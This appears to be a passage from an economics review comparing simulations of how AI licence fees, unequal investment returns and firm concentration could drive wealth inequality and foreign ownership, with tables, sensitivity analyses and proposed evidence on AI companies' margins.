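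None of the models below includes influence over governments. Wossnig's simulation covers wealth and ownership, but he notes that it leaves out lobbying, threats to withdraw from a country and retaliation by the owner's home government.

### Wossnig's simulated economy

The model has 2,000 households, a firm sector, a government and the rest of the world, and runs for 600 periods. In the version with AI, each period works roughly as follows:

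1. Robots and routine workers do routine work, and AI and cognitive workers do cognitive work. The machines' share of tasks follows a preset curve, from half to about 95% in routine work and 99% in cognitive work.
2. The owner of the AI takes a quarter of the value added in cognitive work as a licence fee. Wages and the ordinary return on machines take the rest.
3. Households spend 85% of their labour income, 35% of their capital income and 3% of the value of their shares, and save what remains.
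4. Each household's shares earn their own rate of return, and a household with a high return this year will probably have one next year too. About half of an advantage is left after eight years.
5. About 2% of households die, and newcomers with little wealth take their places.

Wealth becomes concentrated because returns are unequal. Households with high returns for many years in a row pull far ahead, though deaths keep the gap from growing indefinitely. Wossnig tested three standard deviations of returns in an economy with no government and no AI licence fee. The Gini coefficient runs from 0, when all households have the same wealth, to 1, when one household has everything.

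| Spread of returns | Gini coefficient | Wealth of the top 1% | Wealth of the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.44 | 12% | 35% |
| 0.05 | 0.63 | 24% | 53% |
| 0.07 | 0.75 | 39% | 68% |

Changing the spread of household returns by two percentage points therefore either halves the wealth of the top 1% or raises it by more than half, depending on the direction. Wossnig takes the central value of 5% from a study by Fagereng and colleagues. Moll and colleagues quote two other figures from the same study, 8.6% when richer households count for more and 22.1% when all households count equally. Both lie outside the range in the table. They also include temporary luck, so they aren't direct substitutes for Wossnig's figure, but they show how much the result depends on which measure of the spread a modeller adopts.

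### The owner's licence fee

The licence fee is the part of the model specific to AI. Competition drives down the return on robots and computers, so the fee is the only lasting surplus in the automated economy. As noted earlier, its size is illustrative. It is a quarter of the value of cognitive work, which makes up about half of output, so the fee is about an eighth of output.

Wossnig regards that eighth as a minimum, because an owner could raise its prices as customers come to depend on AI, or AI companies could take over work that other firms now do. The table shows the effect of both when the owner is foreign.

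| Assumption | Fee as a share of output | Foreign share of the country's capital |
|---|---|---|
| Fee stays at a quarter of cognitive value added | About an eighth | About 70% |
| Owner's pricing power grows with automation | About a quarter | 82% |
| AI takes over a growing part of output | About a fifth | 95% to 99% |
| Both | Nearly half | 95% to 99% |

The 70% share depends on an assumption about trade. In the basic version, the foreign owner can spend its fees only on the host country's assets, so it gradually buys up the capital stock. If it spent all its fees on the host's goods instead, its share would fall to zero, but output would fall to about 70% of its earlier level. Wossnig's central assumption is that half the fees are spent on goods, based on data on multinational companies in general.

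When the owner is domestic, the fee raises the Gini coefficient from about 0.54 to 0.60 and the share of the top 10% from 44% to 47%. The share of the top 1% stays at about 17% because Wossnig distributes the fee to shareholders in proportion to the shares they already hold. With a fee worth 13% of output, the top 1% receive about 2% of output if they hold 17% of all shares, but they would receive nearly 8% if they held 60% of the AI companies' shares. The model therefore can't show whether AI will enrich the very richest without data on who owns the AI companies.

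### Which parameters drive the results

Wossnig's global sensitivity analysis varies eight parameters together in about 1,150 runs. Each parameter's total Sobol index is the share of the variance in an outcome that involves that parameter, alone or in combination with others. For the Gini coefficient, the index is about 0.61 for the spread of returns, 0.24 for their persistence and 0.11 for the turnover of households. The indices for tax avoidance and capital flight are only 0.05 to 0.06 each, although another analysis of the same size gave values nearer 0.13.

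Wossnig finds this reassuring, since people's responses to taxes are the hardest parameters to estimate. But in his appendix he describes the level and spread of returns as "among the least-settled inputs empirically". The analysis is useful for showing that the spread is the number to measure, but it doesn't show that anyone has measured it well. A Sobol index also depends on the range the modeller allows for each parameter, so a narrow range can make an important parameter seem unimportant.

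The analysis leaves out the licence fee, which Wossnig added in a later version of the model. When he varied that version's parameters one at a time, foreign ownership depended most on how much of the fee the owner spends on goods, and unemployment changed by more than twenty percentage points depending on the share of displaced work that becomes joblessness. The ranking of taxes stayed the same for fees from 10% to 40% of cognitive value added. With a 25% fee, a 15% tax on robots' income lowered the foreign share of capital only from 69% to 64%, while a 10% levy on AI revenue lowered it to 51%.

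Wossnig has not yet matched this version to observed income shares, foreign investment or AI companies' margins, so its rankings are more credible than its magnitudes.

### One wealth distribution, several explanations

The model's 24% for the top 1% is realistic, but very different mechanisms can produce it. Suppose each fortune grows 1.3 percentage points a year faster than the economy and has a 2% chance each year of disappearing. After *t* years, a fraction e^(−0.02t) of the fortunes survive, each e^(0.013t) times its original size. The fraction of fortunes that exceed *x* times the starting size is then

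x^(−0.02/0.013) = x^(−1.54)

This is a Pareto distribution, which the top of real wealth distributions roughly follows. The richest 1% own 20% of all wealth. Only the ratio of the two rates matters, so fortunes that grow 2.6 points faster and disappear at 4% a year give the same distribution.

If AI made fortunes grow half a percentage point faster, however, the top 1% would eventually own 63% of wealth in the first economy and 35% in the second. Researchers can't tell the two economies apart from a snapshot of today's wealth, but they could with records that follow the same families over time, because fortunes disappear twice as often in the second.

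In random-exchange models, wealth passes between pairs of people by chance. *The Affine Wealth Model* (Li, Boghosian and Li, 2016) adds an advantage for the richer party, some redistribution and the possibility of debt. The model matches American wealth surveys over 27 years with an average error below 0.16%, with its parameters adjusted as the distribution changes. In another agent-based model, from *Inequality in a model of capitalist economy* (2024), a few simple rules produce both a realistic two-part distribution of wealth and a division into two classes.

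Wossnig's first version used random exchange. He replaced it with unequal returns because critics objected that random exchange imposed concentration instead of explaining it. Unequal returns are a better basis, since economists can measure them in household records without looking at the wealth distribution. But the change wasn't needed to match that distribution, which random exchange fits very well.

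The way a model generates inequality affects its policy advice. In Wossnig's model, a 2% wealth tax lowers the Gini coefficient from 0.63 to 0.15, while an income tax that funds a universal basic income lowers it only to 0.58. He acknowledges that this contrast partly results from how he generates inequality. The model also transfers shares to the state at book value, with no fall in their price, so he treats the wealth tax's effect as an upper bound.

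Moll and colleagues offer another explanation, using an equilibrium model rather than an agent-based one. Automation raises the demand for capital. Savers supply more capital only at a higher return, so the return rises and investors' fortunes grow faster. They assume that automation caused the whole rise in capital's share of income between 1980 and 2014, from 34.5% to 42.8%. In the model, this raises the gap that drives the growth of investors' wealth from 4 to 5.2 percentage points a year. The index of top income inequality rises from 0.54 to 0.65, about 70% of the actual increase. If the whole income distribution were exactly Pareto, that would raise the top 1%'s share of income from 12% to 20%.

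The team points out that higher markups or lower taxes on capital would have identical effects on top inequality if they changed capital's after-tax share by the same amount. Inheritance enters the model through the chance of losing a fortune, which they set at 4.5% a year. That chance covers bad luck, heirs who squander the money and people who leave nothing to their children, so a change in any of these would also alter the top of the distribution.

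Evidence other than the wealth distribution could help distinguish automation from markups, because the two affect wages and investment differently. The evidence so far is mixed. Moll and colleagues find that capital has grown relative to output about as much as their account of automation implies. But large American companies have invested less even as their profits rose, which fits rising markups better.

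The model also compares only the economy's long-run states, and Moll and colleagues say it can't reproduce how fast top incomes rose. A forecast of wealth concentration in 2035 would have to get that speed right. One proposed remedy is to include lasting differences in returns between households, as Wossnig's model does.

### Models in which companies become dominant

Wossnig treats all producers as one representative firm, so no firm in his model gains or loses market share. Terranova and Turco (2022), in *Concentration, stagnation and inequality*, simulate competition between firms. Some firms invent and sell machines, and others use them to make consumer goods. Firms that have spent more on research can use better machines, so their costs fall and customers move to them. A firm increases its markup by a small random step when its market share is above average and rising, and reduces it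 when its share is below average or falling.

All the firms start out equal, but within 250 periods a few dominate. What happens next depends on whether machine makers may copy one another. They spend half of their research budget on imitation in the baseline and none of it in the alternative, which represents strict patents.

| Long-run average | Imitation allowed | No imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Herfindahl-Hirschman index | 128 | 1,738 |
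| Markup over labour cost | 6% | 181% |
| Profit share of income | 14.5% | 57% |
| Unemployment | 4.3% | 10.7% |
| Growth per period | 0.33% | 0.17% |

About 78 equal-sized firms would produce an index of 128, and fewer than six would produce an index of 1,738. The markup without imitation is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 149 percentage points across the 25 runs.

Terranova and Turco compared the model with American data from 1959 to 2019. Simulated output, consumption, investment and unemployment fluctuate together much as the real ones do. None of these series measures markups or concentration, so the match provides little evidence about how much firms imitate. The estimated American markup of 61% lies between the markups in the two scenarios, although the estimate uses a broader measure of cost. A modeller could make the model produce 61% by adjusting either the imitation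 budget or the size of the step by which dominant firms raise their markups. With 61% as the only target, the two parameters would be as hard to separate as the job-loss and job-finding rates were.

Barriers to competition also matter in Dawid and Neugart's model of automation, described earlier. *Distributional Effects of Technological Regime Changes* (Dawid and Hepp, 2021) uses a calibrated model of a whole economy to study how different kinds of technological change alter industry concentration and wage inequality. *Growth, Concentration and Inequality in a Unified Schumpeter Mark I + II model* (Mellacher, 2021) reproduces a large set of stylised facts about growth, concentration and inequality, but this by itself is weak evidence for the model.

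*Firm Heterogeneity, Market Power and Macroeconomic Fragility* (2022) tests an equilibrium model more directly. It sets the model's parameters to match American markups and the spread of firms' revenues, then compares the model's market concentration, which it did not target, with data on local markets. The median market has a concentration index of about 2,000 in the model and 2,200 in the data. The most concentrated tenth of markets have an index above about 5,000 in the model and 4,800 in the data. Builders of agent-based models could run the same check.

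### Evidence that would fix the size of the fee

AI companies' current accounts don't reveal the size of Wossnig's fee, because it depends on how much a leading company must keep spending to stay ahead. A high margin on each sale isn't enough to show that a company earns the fee. Suppose a company has revenue of $10 billion and spends $4 billion on running its models and $7 billion on research and training. It keeps 60% of its revenue after running costs but still loses $1 billion. If competition eased and $2 billion of research were enough to stay ahead, it would make $4 billion, or 40% of revenue. When Wossnig wrote in June 2026, the leading companies didn't expect steady profits until about 2029 or 2030.

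Falling prices are also ambiguous evidence about profit margins. Wossnig reports an estimate by Dave Friedman, a critic of taxes on AI use, that the price of a given amount of AI text falls about two-hundredfold a year. If running costs fell as fast, the margin would not change.

A better measure would compare prices for models of similar ability and running cost. Anyone can download an open-weight model and sell access to it, so competition should push its price close to the cost of running it. If a closed model that costs the same to run sold for a third more, a quarter of its price would be margin. Modellers could also measure how many sales a company loses when it raises its price. A company that loses 4% of its sales for each 1% increase makes the most profit when a quarter of its price is margin, and one that loses 10% makes the most when a tenth is.

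Early signs suggest that competition is strong. Wossnig cites figures from early 2026 showing that customers of at least one service that routes requests between models used Chinese open-weight models more than American ones. One venture-capital investor estimated that between a fifth and a third of the start-ups it sees run on open-weight models, and that about four in five of those, or roughly 16% to 27% of all the start-ups it sees, use a Chinese one. When competition removes the fee in Wossnig's model, foreign ownership falls from 69% towards zero.

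On the other hand, a company that controls something its rivals need can weaken them without having the best product. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) analyses this for AI companies, and notes that competition authorities in America and Europe list it among the main risks. Chips are a possible example. Wossnig assumes that anyone can rent similar chips, so the fee goes to the model's owner. If chips stayed scarce, much of the fee would go to chipmakers instead, and data on AI laboratories' margins alone would understate the total.

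Even a well-measured margin wouldn't directly give today's value of Wossnig's parameter, because he defines it as a share of all cognitive work. If companies spent 2% of that work's value on AI, a 50% margin would make the fee only 1%. The margin would still be useful, because the two numbers nearly coincide once AI does nearly all cognitive work. The best natural experiments occur when an open-weight model catches up with a closed one. A lasting fee of a quarter becomes more plausible if the closed model's owner can keep its price and customers for a year afterwards, but Wossnig's central value is too high if the owner has to cut its price to near the running cost within weeks.
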